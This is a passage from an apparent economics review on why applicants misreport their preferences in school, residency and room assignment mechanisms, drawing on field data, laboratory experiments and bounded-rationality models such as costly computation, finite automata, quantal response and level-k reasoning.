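Most of these misreports did no damage, because the applicants would not have received funding whatever they reported. To estimate how many applicants had lost a scholarship, Hassidim and colleagues corrected the lists and reran the match. Moving each funded place just above its unfunded counterpart would have won a scholarship for 3 of 130 applicants, and moving it to the top of the list would have won one for 10.

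*Strategic 'Mistakes'* (Artemov, Che and He, 2017) found the same pattern in Australian college admissions. A noticeable fraction of applicants submitted lists that could only hurt them, but most of these lists did not affect the result. Rees-Jones and Shorrer compare Israel, Australia and Hungary. Among applicants whose lists could reveal this kind of misreport, between 17% and 35% had made one. The share of misreports that affected the result was 2% to 8% in Israel, 1% to 20% in Australia and 12% to 19% in Hungary.

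These figures are low, but the losses can be large. Israeli applicants whose misreports mattered lost more than $5,000 on average. Averaged over all 130 misreports, the loss was between $115 and $385 each, which is a lot to lose from a change that can't bring any benefit.

Whether a harmless misreport was a mistake depends on what the applicant knew when she made it. If she was certain she wouldn't get the scholarship, she lost nothing by leaving it out and saved a little effort. But if she thought she had a 5% chance, leaving it out meant giving up that chance. Saving effort can't explain why 73 applicants listed the funded place but ranked it below the unfunded one.

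Low stakes cannot explain the medical students' behaviour either. Rees-Jones and Skowronek gave every student some chance at every programme, so any misreport lowered the student's expected payment. Students with low scores had less to lose, which may partly explain why they misreported more often. But 14% of students near the top, who had the most to lose, also misreported.

### Too many hypothetical cases?

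The economist Shengwu Li proposed an influential explanation in 2017. To see that the truth is best, a person usually has to compare her possible reports separately for each set of reports the others might make. People who are bad at this contingent reasoning may instead compare a bad outcome from the truth with a good outcome from a misreport.

In the three-person example, person 1 ranks the items b, a, c. If she reports this truthfully under RSD, she might get c, because the others may choose before her and take b and a. If she reports a, b, c instead, she might get b, because someone else may already have taken a. So the misreport can turn out better than the truth, but only if the others behave differently in the two cases.

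Now suppose that people take turns choosing instead of submitting lists. On her turn, Person 1 sees what is left and picks something. If b is there, she can take it, and any other choice gets her something worse. Li calls a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if, at any point where a person could first deviate from the honest strategy, the worst outcome of staying honest is at least as good as the best outcome of deviating. RSD meets this condition when people take turns but not when they submit lists.

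In Li's own experiment, participants misreported in nearly 30% of lists, while only 2.6% failed to pick the best available prize when they took turns. This is weaker support than it looks, because taking turns also requires fewer decisions. Somebody who ranks four items makes three real choices, compared with at most one for somebody who picks a single item.

Schmelzer (2018), in *Strategy-Proofness of Stochastic Assignment Mechanisms*, separated the two effects. Participants in groups of four competed for prizes worth €10, €7, €4 and €1. In the turn-taking version, each chose from four sets of prizes without knowing which choice would count.

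| Version | Measure | Share playing the best strategy |
|---|---|---|
| RSD, taking turns | The choice that counted was right | 95% |
| RSD, taking turns | All four choices were right | 78% |
| RSD, submitting lists | The whole list was right | 86% |
| TTC, submitting lists | The whole list was right | 53% |

Much of the benefit of taking turns may come from giving people fewer chances to make a mistake. When a participant had to get all her choices right, taking turns was no longer better than submitting a list. Of the 64 participants who took turns, 16 had only one prize left to choose from at the choice that counted. Three of the other 48 chose wrong, an error rate of about 6%. At that rate, a participant would get three choices in a row right about 82% of the time, which is close to the result for lists.

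The 33-point gap between TTC and RSD with lists is harder to explain with Li's theory, because neither version is obviously strategy-proof. Under TTC, the most common misreport was to put the second choice first. Perhaps people see the item they start with as something to bargain with, and ask for a trade they expect somebody to accept. RSD has no trades, so people would have no reason to think this way.

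Schmelzer also tested participants' reasoning with two small games. The 14 people who reasoned perfectly about an opponent in one game all played their best strategy in the assignment task, as did 19 of the 21 who seemed not to think about the opponent at all in the other game. Of the 192 in between, 72% did. The groups at the extremes are small, but the pattern makes sense. Someone who never considers the others has no reason to depart from her true ranking, while someone who considers them a little may see a danger without realising that the mechanism already removes it.

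Other experiments show that people still make mistakes in obviously strategy-proof mechanisms. Bó and Hakimov (2022), in *Pick-an-Object Mechanisms*, tested an obviously strategy-proof version of TTC. Participants made the right move 93% of the time when it was to take their favourite item, but only 56% of the time when they had to pass and wait for something better. Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024), in *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, asked pairs of people to divide 20 units of a good, of which each person wanted a certain amount and no more. An obviously strategy-proof procedure produced the intended division no more often than asking people directly how much they wanted. Individual decisions were better, but people had to make several of them. Letting participants see how their reports would affect the result before they made them final helped a great deal.

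Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved that, in general, no obviously strategy-proof procedure can produce the same assignments as DA. A city that wants its school assignments to respect priorities therefore has to convince people that truthful reporting is best under a rule where this is not obvious in Li's sense.

### Knowing the steps without seeing the point

Cities usually try to build this trust by explaining how the algorithm works. In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) tested whether that is the right thing to explain. They gave 542 people one of five descriptions each of the same DA mechanism. About half were Cornell students and the rest were online participants. Everyone then played ten rounds for money against three computerised participants and answered 18 questions about strategy-proofness,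 such as whether you might sometimes have to rank the most valuable prize second or lower.

The traditional description took people through DA's applications and rejections, and 76% of them could then calculate an outcome correctly on the first attempt. But the group scored only 56% on the questions about strategy-proofness, while a control group that had learned almost nothing about the mechanism scored 54%. Guessing would give about 50%, because each question had two possible answers.

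The most successful description left out the algorithm. People read that the other participants' rankings and the priorities determine a menu of prizes a person could get, and that she receives the prize on the menu that she ranked highest. Her own ranking can't change the menu, so she can't gain by misstating her preferences. People who read this description scored 71%, compared with 62% for those who read a plain-language version of the textbook definition of strategy-proofness.

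| Description | Score on strategy-proofness | Truthful rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | 54% | 48% |
| How DA works, traditional | 56% | 56% |
| How DA works, with the menu calculated | 58% | 50% |
| Textbook definition | 62% | 53% |
| Menu, without the algorithm | 71% | 59% |

Participants' behaviour changed less than their understanding. The right-hand column also shows that many people are honest by default. Participants who knew almost nothing about the mechanism submitted their true ranking 48% of the time, even though four prizes can be ranked in 24 ways.

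Individuals differed sharply in ways the averages don't show. People who scored below about 75% told the truth about half the time, with little difference between higher and lower scorers. Above that level, most people told the truth in 80% to 100% of rounds. Partial understanding seems to help little here, which resembles Schmelzer's finding that intermediate reasoners did worst. The comparison between individuals doesn't prove that understanding made people truthful, since careful people may be more likely both to understand and to tell the truth. But it suggests that an explanation has to raise people's understanding above a threshold before it changes what they do.

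People who don't understand a mechanism often seem to borrow a strategy from elsewhere. Avoiding schools that are hard to get into, for example, makes sense under the Boston mechanism and in many ordinary applications. *Misunderstanding the Match* (Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey at one American medical school in which 88 of 140 students said that how competitive they thought they were would influence their residency list at least moderately. Rees-Jones and Shorrer quote interviews with parents in Denver and New Orleans who listed only one or two schools because they feared that "the system" would use any sign of flexibility to send their child to a school with empty seats. That precaution would make sense if a human official with places to fill were making the assignments. Rees-Jones and Shorrer find borrowed strategies a natural explanation, but note that no experiment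 has yet been designed mainly to test it.

### When a misreport is not an error

All of this assumes that people care only about which item they get. If they also care about disappointment, or about how high they ranked the item, misreporting can be their best response under DA.

Take the student from the earlier school choice example, who values A at 1 and B at 0.9 and can rank A first under DA without risking B. Suppose that she compares her result with what her list had led her to expect, and that a loss weighs λ times as much as an equal gain. If her chance at A is p and A is worth d more to her than B, ranking A first changes her utility by

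pd + p(1 − p)d − λp(1 − p)d

The first term is the ordinary benefit. The second is her pleasure at getting A when she might have got B, and the third is her disappointment at getting B when she might have got A. The total is negative whenever (λ − 1)(1 − p) exceeds 1. If losses weigh two and a half times as much as gains, she should rank B first when her chance at A is below one in three. This fits the finding that people with poor prospects misreport most.

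Bnaya Dreyfuss, Ori Heffetz and Matthew Rabin used this kind of loss aversion to reinterpret Li's experiment. Someone who picks a prize on her turn gets it at once, so she has no time to hope for it and no reason to protect herself from disappointment. Loss aversion and Li's theory therefore both predict more honesty when people take turns, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. In a later experiment with four versions of DA, which Kloosterman and Troyan describe, Dreyfuss and other co-authors found more truth-telling in the versions where loss aversion predicted it. They also found much more misreporting than the model could account for, and called loss aversion an incomplete explanation. Rees-Jones and Skowronek looked for a related effect by asking half of their medical students where they expected to match and reminding them of the answer as they ranked. This made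 no difference, though a reminder may be too weak to change what people hope for.

Kloosterman and Troyan studied a simpler idea, that people enjoy an item more if they ranked it higher. They got it partly from school officials, who told them that parents don't like getting a school from low on their list. In the example, if a school is worth r more to the student when she ranks it first instead of second, she should rank B first when (1 − p)r is greater than 0.1p. That requires r to exceed 0.1 if she has an even chance at A, but only about 0.011 if her chance is one in ten.

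To measure this extra utility, they had participants price 20 real objects and then rank five of them, including a backpack, a water bottle and a mug, under either RSD or the Boston mechanism. Each participant received one object and priced it again. Under RSD, people who got their first choice valued it at $2.87 more than before, while those who got their fifth choice valued it at $0.69 less. Under Boston, the increase for a first choice was only about $0.60, and the average changes showed no clear pattern across ranks, although rank did predict the change in value in a regression with controls.

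Changing preferences could also explain the RSD result. A participant who came to like the backpack more after first pricing it would both rank it higher and value it more the second time, even if she didn't care about ranks. This would explain the weaker pattern under Boston, where people have strategic reasons to rank an object highly. It would also help explain why only 40% of rankings under RSD matched the original prices, well below the usual rates in experiments with money. Some of the rankings that didn't match may have been truthful reports of changed preferences.

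Schmelzer's comparison of TTC and RSD tests both theories better than intended. Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Tayfun Sönmez proved in 1998 that, when TTC starts from a random allocation, the two mechanisms give everyone the same lottery for any set of submitted rankings. A person who dreads disappointment or enjoys getting her first choice therefore has the same reasons to misreport under both, unless she expects others to behave differently under each. Yet 47% of participants misreported under TTC and only 14% under RSD with lists. Unusual preferences may account for some of the 14%, but most of the difference must come from how people understood the two procedures.

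## How does decision theory model limited reasoners?

People in these experiments don't manipulate optimally, but that alone doesn't tell us what they will do instead. Decision theorists have tried to predict this by making the limits of reasoning part of the decision problem. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2014), a survey cited in papers on manipulation bounds, covers two approaches, one in which thinking itself lowers the agent's utility and one in which it doesn't but the agent has little memory. The survey doesn't study assignment mechanisms or how people report their preferences, so we have to work out what its models imply for rankings.

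In 1952, the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that a worse method of deciding may be preferable if the better one takes too much computation. Three years later, the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing "economic man" with someone whose choices fit the information and computing capacity that people have, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts. Simon's alternative to maximizing was satisficing, in which a person sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that reaches it.

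Suppose person 1 in the three-person PS example is satisfied with an expected utility of 0.7. She would accept whichever of three reports she considered first: the truth (0.75), the misreport b, c, a (which changes nothing), or the best response a, b, c (0.80). She would reject the three harmful misreports, which yield at most 0.47. If she aspired to 0.78, she would keep looking until she found a, b, c. Satisficing can therefore explain missed gains and pointless misreports, but its predictions depend on an aspiration level that nobody observes.

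### Paying to think

Ariel Rubinstein proposed in 1986 that players in a game choose a machine to play for them and pay for its complexity. Halpern and Pass (2010), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, adapted this idea to individual decisions. In what they call a computational decision problem, a person chooses an algorithm, and the algorithm chooses the action. The problem specifies the possible states of the world, the information she starts with (her type), and how likely she thinks each combination is. It also specifies which algorithms she can use, and what each one would output and how complex it would be in each case. She picks the algorithm M with the highest expected utility:

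expected utility of M = sum over all states s and types t of Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, output of M, complexity of M)

Complexity can stand for running time, memory, the length of the program, or how hard the algorithm is to think of.

In the survey's main example, someone is asked whether a number is prime. A correct answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. If computation took no time or effort, she should always work out the answer. If it does, she may prefer a quick method that is usually right, or run a program for a while and pass if it hasn't finished. In the formal version, the number is below 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) and she has 2²⁰ steps (about a million) before a penalty of 10 applies. A correct answer is worth 10 and passing is worth 1, so a late correct answer is worth nothing after the penalty.

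With these dollar amounts, someone facing a random number below 2⁴⁰ could always answer "not prime" and earn over $900 on average without any computation, because only about one in 27 such numbers is prime. The payoffs in *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) avoid this problem. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000 and passing earns $1, so she should answer only if she is at least 99.9% sure.

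The number is either prime or not, so if the person could choose her algorithm after seeing it, the best one would simply print the right answer. But she doesn't know which answer is right. Halpern and colleagues therefore include mathematically impossible states, such as one in which 15 is prime, and let her assign probabilities to them. She can also be wrong about how long an algorithm takes or how reliable it is.

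The same framework can explain why people give too much weight to what they hear first. Suppose someone has to guess which of two equally likely possibilities is true, and a correct guess is worth 1. She can read independent signals, each of which is right 70% of the time and costs 0.02 to read. If she follows the majority, she is right 70% of the time with one signal, 78% with three, 84% with five and 87% with seven. The sixth and seventh signals together add 0.037 to her expected payoff but cost 0.04. If she has to fix the number in advance, she should read five signals and ignore the rest, even if all the later ones would have pointed the other way.

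Halpern and colleagues explain belief polarization, in which the same evidence leads two people to opposite conclusions, in much the same way. Suppose two people start with opposite leanings, each worth one signal, and stop reading once one possibility is three signals ahead, counting their leaning. The evidence consists of two signals for the first possibility followed by six for the second. The person who leaned towards the first possibility stops after two signals, convinced of it. The other reads four more and stops, convinced of the second. A parent who has heard from neighbours that it is risky to rank popular schools first may likewise stop listening before the district explains that it isn't.

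### What is the best report worth?

Halpern and Pass also apply the framework to status quo bias, people's tendency to stick with what they have. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, those who already had a plan chose the new options much less often than new professors did. Someone who is fairly happy with her plan can reasonably decide that comparing the alternatives isn't worth the effort.

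A truthful ranking can serve as the status quo in a reporting problem. Person 1 knows her own preferences, so she can submit her true ranking without any analysis and get 0.75. Suppose analysing the alternatives lowers her payoff by k and always leads her to submit a, b, c. She gets 0.80 − k, so the truth is her best choice if k is above 0.05.

A cost above 0.05 also makes truth-telling by all three people an equilibrium, because persons 2 and 3 gain nothing by misreporting when the others are honest. *Algorithmic Rationality* makes the more general point that if nobody can gain more than ε by changing strategy, the situation becomes an exact equilibrium once a change costs more than ε. Halpern and Pass find this most convincing when a designer gives people the equilibrium strategy and any other strategy takes work. A form that asks families to list schools in order of preference roughly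 fits that description.

The threshold of 0.05 is too high if person 1 doesn't know in advance that there is anything to gain. If she thinks the probability of a 0.05 gain is q, and she pays for the analysis whether or not she finds one, it is worth doing only if

k < 0.05q

If she considers every combination of the others' rankings equally likely, q is only 4/36, and she is better off not thinking about it if the cost of doing so is above about 0.006. This cost includes finding out the others' rankings as well as the calculation.

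If her favourite item is worth $10 to her, a gain of 0.006 is worth about 6 cents, which pays for 17 seconds of her time at $12 an hour. A sure gain of 0.05 would justify two and a half minutes. For a school place worth $10,000, the same gains are worth about $56 and $500, but the calculation takes no longer. Models of costly thinking therefore predict that people will leave a smaller share of the available gain unclaimed as the stakes rise.

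Some information is valuable only because it shortens the calculation. Halpern and Pass imagine a secret number in a safe with a 40-digit binary combination. Learning the first 20 digits reveals nothing about the secret, but it reduces the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million. Similarly, if person 1 were told that only rankings starting with a could help her, she would have two alternatives to check instead of five.

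However, reporting truthfully sometimes takes more effort than it is worth. Mechanism designers often rely on the revelation principle, which holds that any result a mechanism can achieve in equilibrium can also be achieved by one in which people report their private information truthfully. Halpern and Pass show that this principle fails when a full report takes too much effort. A family that would have to visit 40 schools to find out its true ranking may sensibly list the five it already knows.

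Halpern and Pass also concede that their framework can make any strategy optimal if switching to another one takes enough effort. They reply that people do keep using strategies they know are not the best, because changing takes effort. That is plausible, but if we want to explain honest reports by the effort of analysis, we have to measure that effort separately rather than infer it from the same reports.

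The framework also leaves out the effort of choosing the best algorithm, although choosing it may be harder than running it. The economist Reinhard Selten rejected this way of modelling people. He insisted, as *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) recounts, that bounded rationality is not optimization under cognitive constraints. When a problem is unfamiliar and time is short, a person also has to decide how to decide, then how to decide that, and so on. Person 1 faces this regress if she can't tell how long it would take her to analyse PS.

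### Remembering with a few states

The second approach, which goes back to work by Abraham Neyman in 1985, limits the machine instead of lowering the payoff for using it. It usually models people as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies an action, and each new piece of information can move the automaton to another state. The current state is its only memory. For instance, an automaton needs only two states to cooperate with someone until they first cheat and then refuse to cooperate from then on.

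*Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson, 2003) derives the best way to use a memory that has only N states. A person receives signals about which of two possibilities is true, high or low, and each signal is right with probability ρ. After any signal, there is a small chance that she has to decide immediately. With unlimited memory, she would count the signals. With only N states, she should order them from "surely low" to "surely high" and move one state up or down with each signal. Once she reaches either end, she should ignore almost all further signals.

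She should do this because she is best informed in the end states and wants to be in one of them when she has to decide. But she should still leave occasionally, because an end state that she never left would reflect only the evidence that first brought her there. As the chance of having to decide after any given signal approaches zero, her probability of deciding correctly approaches

1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − ρ)/ρ)^(N − 1)]

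With five states and signals that are right 70% of the time, this is about 97%, and more evidence would not raise it. If she never left the end states, it would be 84%. When signals differ in strength, she should ignore all but the strongest one on each side.

These end states, which are hard to leave, can also polarize beliefs. Wilson considers two people with four memory states each, one starting in state 2 and the other in state 3. Both receive a low signal followed by two high ones. The first person drops to state 1 and will probably stay there. The second drops to state 2 and then climbs to state 4. Both end up more confident in their initial view, even though neither had to spend money or effort to get evidence.

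In Wilson's model the truth never changes. Halpern and colleagues studied automata in a world that occasionally switches between good and bad. In each round, the automaton chooses either a safe action with zero payoff or a risky one with a positive payoff in good times and a negative payoff in bad times. Only the risky action produces a signal about whether times are good or bad. Their automaton plays safe in state 0 but sometimes moves to state 1 to try the risky action. Good signals can then move it up a state, and bad signals can move it down a state. It ignores weak signals.

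This simple design does surprisingly well. In one simulation, the risky action yielded 1 in good times and −1 in bad times, and the world switched between the two once in a thousand rounds on average. Someone who always knew whether times were good or bad would have averaged 0.5 per round. An automaton with five states averaged more than 0.4, and one with two states more than 0.15, while choosing at random would have averaged zero. Halpern and colleagues proved that an automaton's average payoff can get arbitrarily close to that of someone who always knows, given enough states and rare enough switches.

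Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2012), in *I'm Doing as Well as I Can*, compare their automata with behaviour in experiments by Ido Erev, Eyal Ert and Alvin Roth, in which people chose between a safe option and one whose payoff depended on what others did. Erev and his co-authors had invited researchers to submit models that predicted people's choices, and the most successful model combined exploration, inertia and reliance on a small sample of past experience. The automata show all three: they explore from state 0, stay put after most signals, and keep only a rough record of recent signals. Halpern, Pass and Seeman describe the match as qualitative, so we can't infer from it how many people behave like automata or how many states they use.

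In *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, Banovetz and Oprea (2022) tested more directly whether people simplify their behaviour to use fewer states. Participants repeatedly chose between two options. Whichever they chose first always paid 0.65. The other also paid the same amount every time, but that amount was equally likely to be 0, 0.65 or 1. The best procedure is to try the second option immediately and go back only if it pays nothing, which takes up to four states. Fewer than half of the participants behaved optimally in a typical task when they had to remember their own choices and payoffs, but as many as 90% did when a computer kept track for them.

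A distracting second task doubled the time people took to decide but did not systematically change the procedures they used. This suggests that people had chosen simpler procedures to avoid keeping track, and were not just making more mistakes because the task was hard.

*What Makes a Rule Complex?* (Oprea, 2020) measured the cost of following a rule by asking people how much they would pay to avoid following it again. They paid more to avoid rules with more states, and more to avoid following a rule in their heads than through a series of actions. The costly-thinking approach needs separate measurements of this kind, although Oprea gave people the rules, while a manipulator has to find her own. To evaluate a single ranking under PS, person 1 has to keep track of who is eating what and how much is left, probably in her head.

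Automata are better suited to modeling experiments with many rounds than a ranking that a family submits once. In Featherstone and Niederle's experiment, for example, a Top student had to notice over 15 rounds that Silver kept filling up in the first round of each assignment. A student with a poor memory might have missed this, but nobody has fitted such an automaton to the data.

### Paying for information

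Person 1 has to find out what the others will report and then work out which ranking is best. In the models above, the difficulty lies mostly in the second task. In rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, it lies in the first. A person chooses what to learn and how precisely, and learning takes more attention the more it reduces her uncertainty. If a student ignores last year's room rankings, she may have decided that they wouldn't change her report often enough to be worth reading. Publishing the rankings would help with the first task, while an online calculator would help with the second.

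Related models apply an information cost to the choice itself. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, trade off utility against the information needed to move away from a default. In the version in *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026), the probability of an action is proportional to

default probability × exp(β × utility)

where β is higher when information is cheaper. At β = 0 the person follows her default, and as β grows she approaches the perfect optimizer.

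To apply this to person 1, suppose her default is to tell the truth half the time and to submit each of the other five rankings 10% of the time. The formula then gives the following probabilities:

| β | Truth | b, c, a (no effect) | a, b, c (best response) | Harmful misreports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 55% | 11% | 12% | 22% |
| 10 | 65% | 13% | 21% | 1% |
| 100 | 3% | 1% | 96% | 0% |

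Truth-telling first rises and then falls sharply as information becomes easier to acquire. By β = 10, harmful misreports have nearly disappeared, but she still misses the best response about four times in five. Relative to truth-telling, the harmful rankings lower her payoff by at least 0.28, while the best response raises it by only 0.05, so even with a crude decision process she will avoid the large losses long before she finds the small gain.

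*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) includes an overview of possible sources of bounded rationality. Simon and others asked why perfect rationality describes people badly. Halpern and Pass, Wilson, and researchers studying rational inattention take some limit as given and ask how a person should choose within it. A third group asks whether any fast algorithm could make the ideal choice. Aziz and colleagues address the same kind of question by proving that finding a best response under PS is NP-hard.

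Liu's own theorem also concerns fast algorithms. A person receives a signal and knows the process that produced it, but she has to work out how likely each signal is in each state of the world. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method finds the best action for every such process and signal, unless one action is best in every state. Nor can a fast method guarantee her a better approximation to the best action after every signal than she could guarantee by always taking the same action. But if there are few possible signals and she accepts a small risk of failure, she can do well by simulating the process many times.

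A strategy-proof mechanism falls under Liu's exception. If we treat each combination of the others' reports as a state of the world, reporting truthfully is best in every state, so a person can ignore whatever she hears about the others. Under PS or the Boston mechanism, she may have to interpret what she hears. Liu doesn't study mechanisms, and the theorem is about worst cases, so the theorem doesn't show that a student ranking five rooms faces a hard problem.

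### Harmful misreports are harder to explain

The effort of thinking is a good explanation for why people leave gains unclaimed. The Top students in Featherstone and Niederle's experiment who failed to skip the middle lost about 12 cents a round, which few people would work hard to recover. The explanation still needs some care, because a student who worked out the strategy once could have reused it. Over 15 rounds like the later ones, the loss comes to about $1.80, which would pay for nine minutes of thought at $12 an hour.

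It is harder to explain why people pass up an easy, honest report and end up worse off. If reporting truthfully takes no effort, a person in Halpern and Pass's framework will choose another algorithm only if she expects the gain to outweigh the effort of computation. If her expectations are correct, misreports should help on average. Yet misreporting left the average parent in Freer and colleagues' experiment worse off under every mechanism. The extra effort is even harder to explain under DA, where no misreport can help.

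The theory might do better if the truth isn't everyone's default. A parent who is used to avoiding competitive schools may start from that habit and decide it isn't worth the trouble to check. When all three people in the PS example have the ranking b, a, c, person 1 loses only about 0.03 by habitually putting a first, so she will keep the habit if the effort of checking outweighs that loss. This explains why a bad habit can survive, but not where it came from. It also fits poorly with the Israeli psychology applicants, who had little to check because they had already received emails from the matching system stating that misreporting could only hurt them.

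Random error doesn't explain the pattern either. In the table above, person 1 almost stops making harmful misreports while the best response is still uncommon, but under RM far more parents lost by misreporting than gained. Such error should also make a misreport more common where it helps than where it hurts, which doesn't fit what Hugh-Jones and colleagues found under PS.

A better explanation may be that people misunderstand how the mechanism works. Oprea notes that some problems are difficult even though they need hardly any computation, because the most natural way to think about them is wrong. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door doubles the contestant's chance of winning, yet most people stay. Someone who thinks that people lose out under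 PS by choosing a contested item makes a similar mistake, and might submit a harmful ranking even after careful calculation.

Halpern and colleagues' framework can represent a person who wrongly believes that her algorithm works well, because it lets her assign probability to impossible states, including one in which the algorithm does work well. But the researcher has to supply the mistaken belief, and the effort of computation then explains little of her behavior. Models of strategic thinking that researchers have fitted to actual reports make more specific assumptions about what people believe.

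In Gonczarowski and colleagues' experiment, learning to calculate DA's outcomes hardly improved people's understanding of strategy-proofness, which also suggests that computation is not the main obstacle.

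## Which models predict the reports people actually make?

Most models fitted to behaviour in games let people either mispredict what others will do or fail to choose the best response to it. A model of ranking data has to explain both why people submit too few profitable misreports and why they submit so many useless ones.

### Better reports are only more likely

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium (QRE) in 1995. People in this model predict the others correctly but choose with errors, and costly errors are rarer than cheap ones. Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, give the usual logit form:

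probability of a report = exp(λ × its expected utility) ÷ sum over all reports of exp(λ × expected utility)

The number λ is the precision. At λ = 0 every report is equally likely, and as λ grows the person's behavior approaches a perfect best response. This is the finite-capacity formula from the previous section with the same default probability for every report.

The table applies it with λ = 10 to person 1 in the PS example, who values b at 1, a at 0.9 and c at 0. In the first case, the others report a, b, c and a, c, b, so she does better by misreporting. In the second, both others report her true ranking, b, a, c, and she does best by reporting it too.

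| Report by person 1 | Utility, first case | Probability | Utility, second case | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, a, c (truth) | 0.75 | 27% | 0.63 | 40% |
| b, c, a | 0.75 | 27% | 0.33 | 2% |
| a, b, c | 0.80 | 44% | 0.60 | 29% |
| a, c, b | 0.47 | 2% | 0.60 | 29% |
| c, a, b | 0.25 | 0.2% | 0 | under 0.1% |
| c, b, a | 0.25 | 0.2% | 0 | under 0.1% |

We can check the first case by giving the truth a weight of 1. The harmless misreport b, c, a has the same utility, so its weight is also 1. The best response has 0.05 more utility, so its weight is exp(0.5) = 1.65. The three harmful misreports have a combined weight of about 0.07. The weights add up to 3.72, and the best response's share is 1.65/3.72, or 44%.

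Person 1 misses the best response more than half the time, and 27% of the time she submits a misreport that has no effect. On average she captures about a third of the available gain. In the second case she misreports 60% of the time, even though misreporting can only hurt her. The closeness of the payoffs is enough to produce both results, without assuming that she dislikes lying or misunderstands PS.

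These figures assume that persons 2 and 3 make no errors. In a full QRE they would make errors too, which would shrink the gain from manipulating. If her expected gain fell to 0.01, which is roughly its value when the others report truthfully 73.5% of the time, she would submit a, b, c only about 10% more often than her true preferences.

The formula also works for strategy-proof mechanisms. Suppose a student under DA values school A at 1 and B at 0.5, and is sure to get B if she misses A. If she has a 50% chance of getting A, ranking it first is worth 0.25 more on average than ranking B first, and at λ = 10 the formula predicts that she ranks truthfully 92% of the time. If her chance at A is 5%, the difference falls to 0.025 and she ranks truthfully 56% of the time. This fits a laboratory experiment in which Hassidim and colleagues found that people misreport more when they have reason to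 expect schools will not want them.

In a more direct test at the University of Valencia, 162 students played in groups of three. Each applied to one of two schools and got nothing if it rejected her. A student's favourite school paid €1. The other paid €0.30 in some sessions and €0.70 in the rest, which left everyone's ranking unchanged. One of the problems had two equilibria in which no student chose at random. In one, two students got their favourites, and in the other, all three settled for their second choice. Standard equilibrium theory doesn't predict which will occur, but the logit model predicts that students will settle more often when the second choice pays €0.70.

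When the second choice paid €0.30, groups reached the ambitious outcome in 30% of rounds and the cautious one in 27%. At €0.70, they did so in 20% and 45%. These results were in the predicted direction, although the difference at €0.30 was not statistically significant. The estimated precision was less encouraging. In this problem, it was nearly four times as high in the €0.70 sessions as in the €0.30 sessions, and allowing for risk aversion reduced that gap only slightly.

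A good fit can also mean very little. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved that QRE in its general form can rationalize any distribution of behaviour in any such game if the researcher can choose how the errors are distributed. The logit form fixes that distribution, so data can contradict it, and one of its predictions already looks wrong. Because it gives the truth no special status, person 1 in the first case can never tell the truth more often than she submits b, c, a, and her truth-telling rate stays below a third at any precision. The usual rates under DA are far higher. Giving the truth a default probability of one half, as in the previous section, corrects this, but that default is an extra assumption about people that the payoffs don't imply.

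### Counting steps of reasoning

Level-k models relax the other assumption, that people predict each other correctly. A level-0 person doesn't think strategically. A level-1 person best-responds to level 0, a level-2 person to level 1, and so on. In the related cognitive hierarchy model, each person best-responds to a mixture of all lower levels.

Zhang (2017), in *Essays on Matching Theory*, worked out what level-k reasoning implies for the Boston mechanism, assuming that level-0 students report truthfully because they are asked for their preferences. In one example, Alex, Bob and Charlie compete for one place at each of three schools. School X gives priority to Charlie, then Alex, then Bob, and school Y to Bob, then Alex, then Charlie. Everyone knows all the rankings and priorities.

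| Student | True ranking | First choice reported at level 0 | At level 1 | At level 2 | At level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | X, Y, Z | X | X | X | Z |
| Bob | X, Y, Z | X | Y | Y | Y |
| Charlie | Y, X, Z | Y | Y | X | X |

At level 1, Bob sees that Alex will beat him to X, so he puts Y first. At level 2, Charlie expects this and moves to X, where he has top priority. At level 3, Alex expects to lose both schools and puts Z first. The last column is the allocation that DA would produce from the true rankings, and Zhang proved that this holds in general. Reasoning at each higher level is like working through more of DA's rejections. The result also appears in a later article, *Level-k reasoning in school choice* (Zhang, 2021).

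Alex's last step, putting Z first, can hurt him. If Bob and Charlie are naive, he gets Z, his least favourite, when telling the truth would have got him X. Even if he is right about them, putting Z first gains him nothing, because he would end up there anyway. Zhang simply assumes that people put first the best school they think they can get. Level-k can therefore produce harmful misreports under Boston, but they come from people who overestimate how strategic the others are.

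Zhang simulated markets with 1,000 students and 20 schools, drawing each student's level of sophistication from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2. When students changed only their first choice, those at level 0 got on average their 6th choice, those at levels 2 and 3 about their 3rd, and those at level 5 about their 4th. In a second version, where students knew the level of anyone less sophisticated than themselves, outcomes no longer worsened at high levels. Under DA, the average rank of the school students got was 4.6 at every level.

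The model also fits one experiment that Zhang didn't use. In Featherstone and Niederle's Boston game, the Average students' manipulation took one step of reasoning, and nearly all of them stopped telling the truth. The Top students' manipulation took two steps, and few of them used it consistently. A population mostly at level 1 would behave much like this. However, these results come from the last of 15 rounds, and researchers usually apply level-k to first attempts.

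The model fails on the second half of the same experiment, where preferences and priorities were random. Truthful reporting was the right choice there at every level, yet participants often misreported. The model predicts no misreports under DA.

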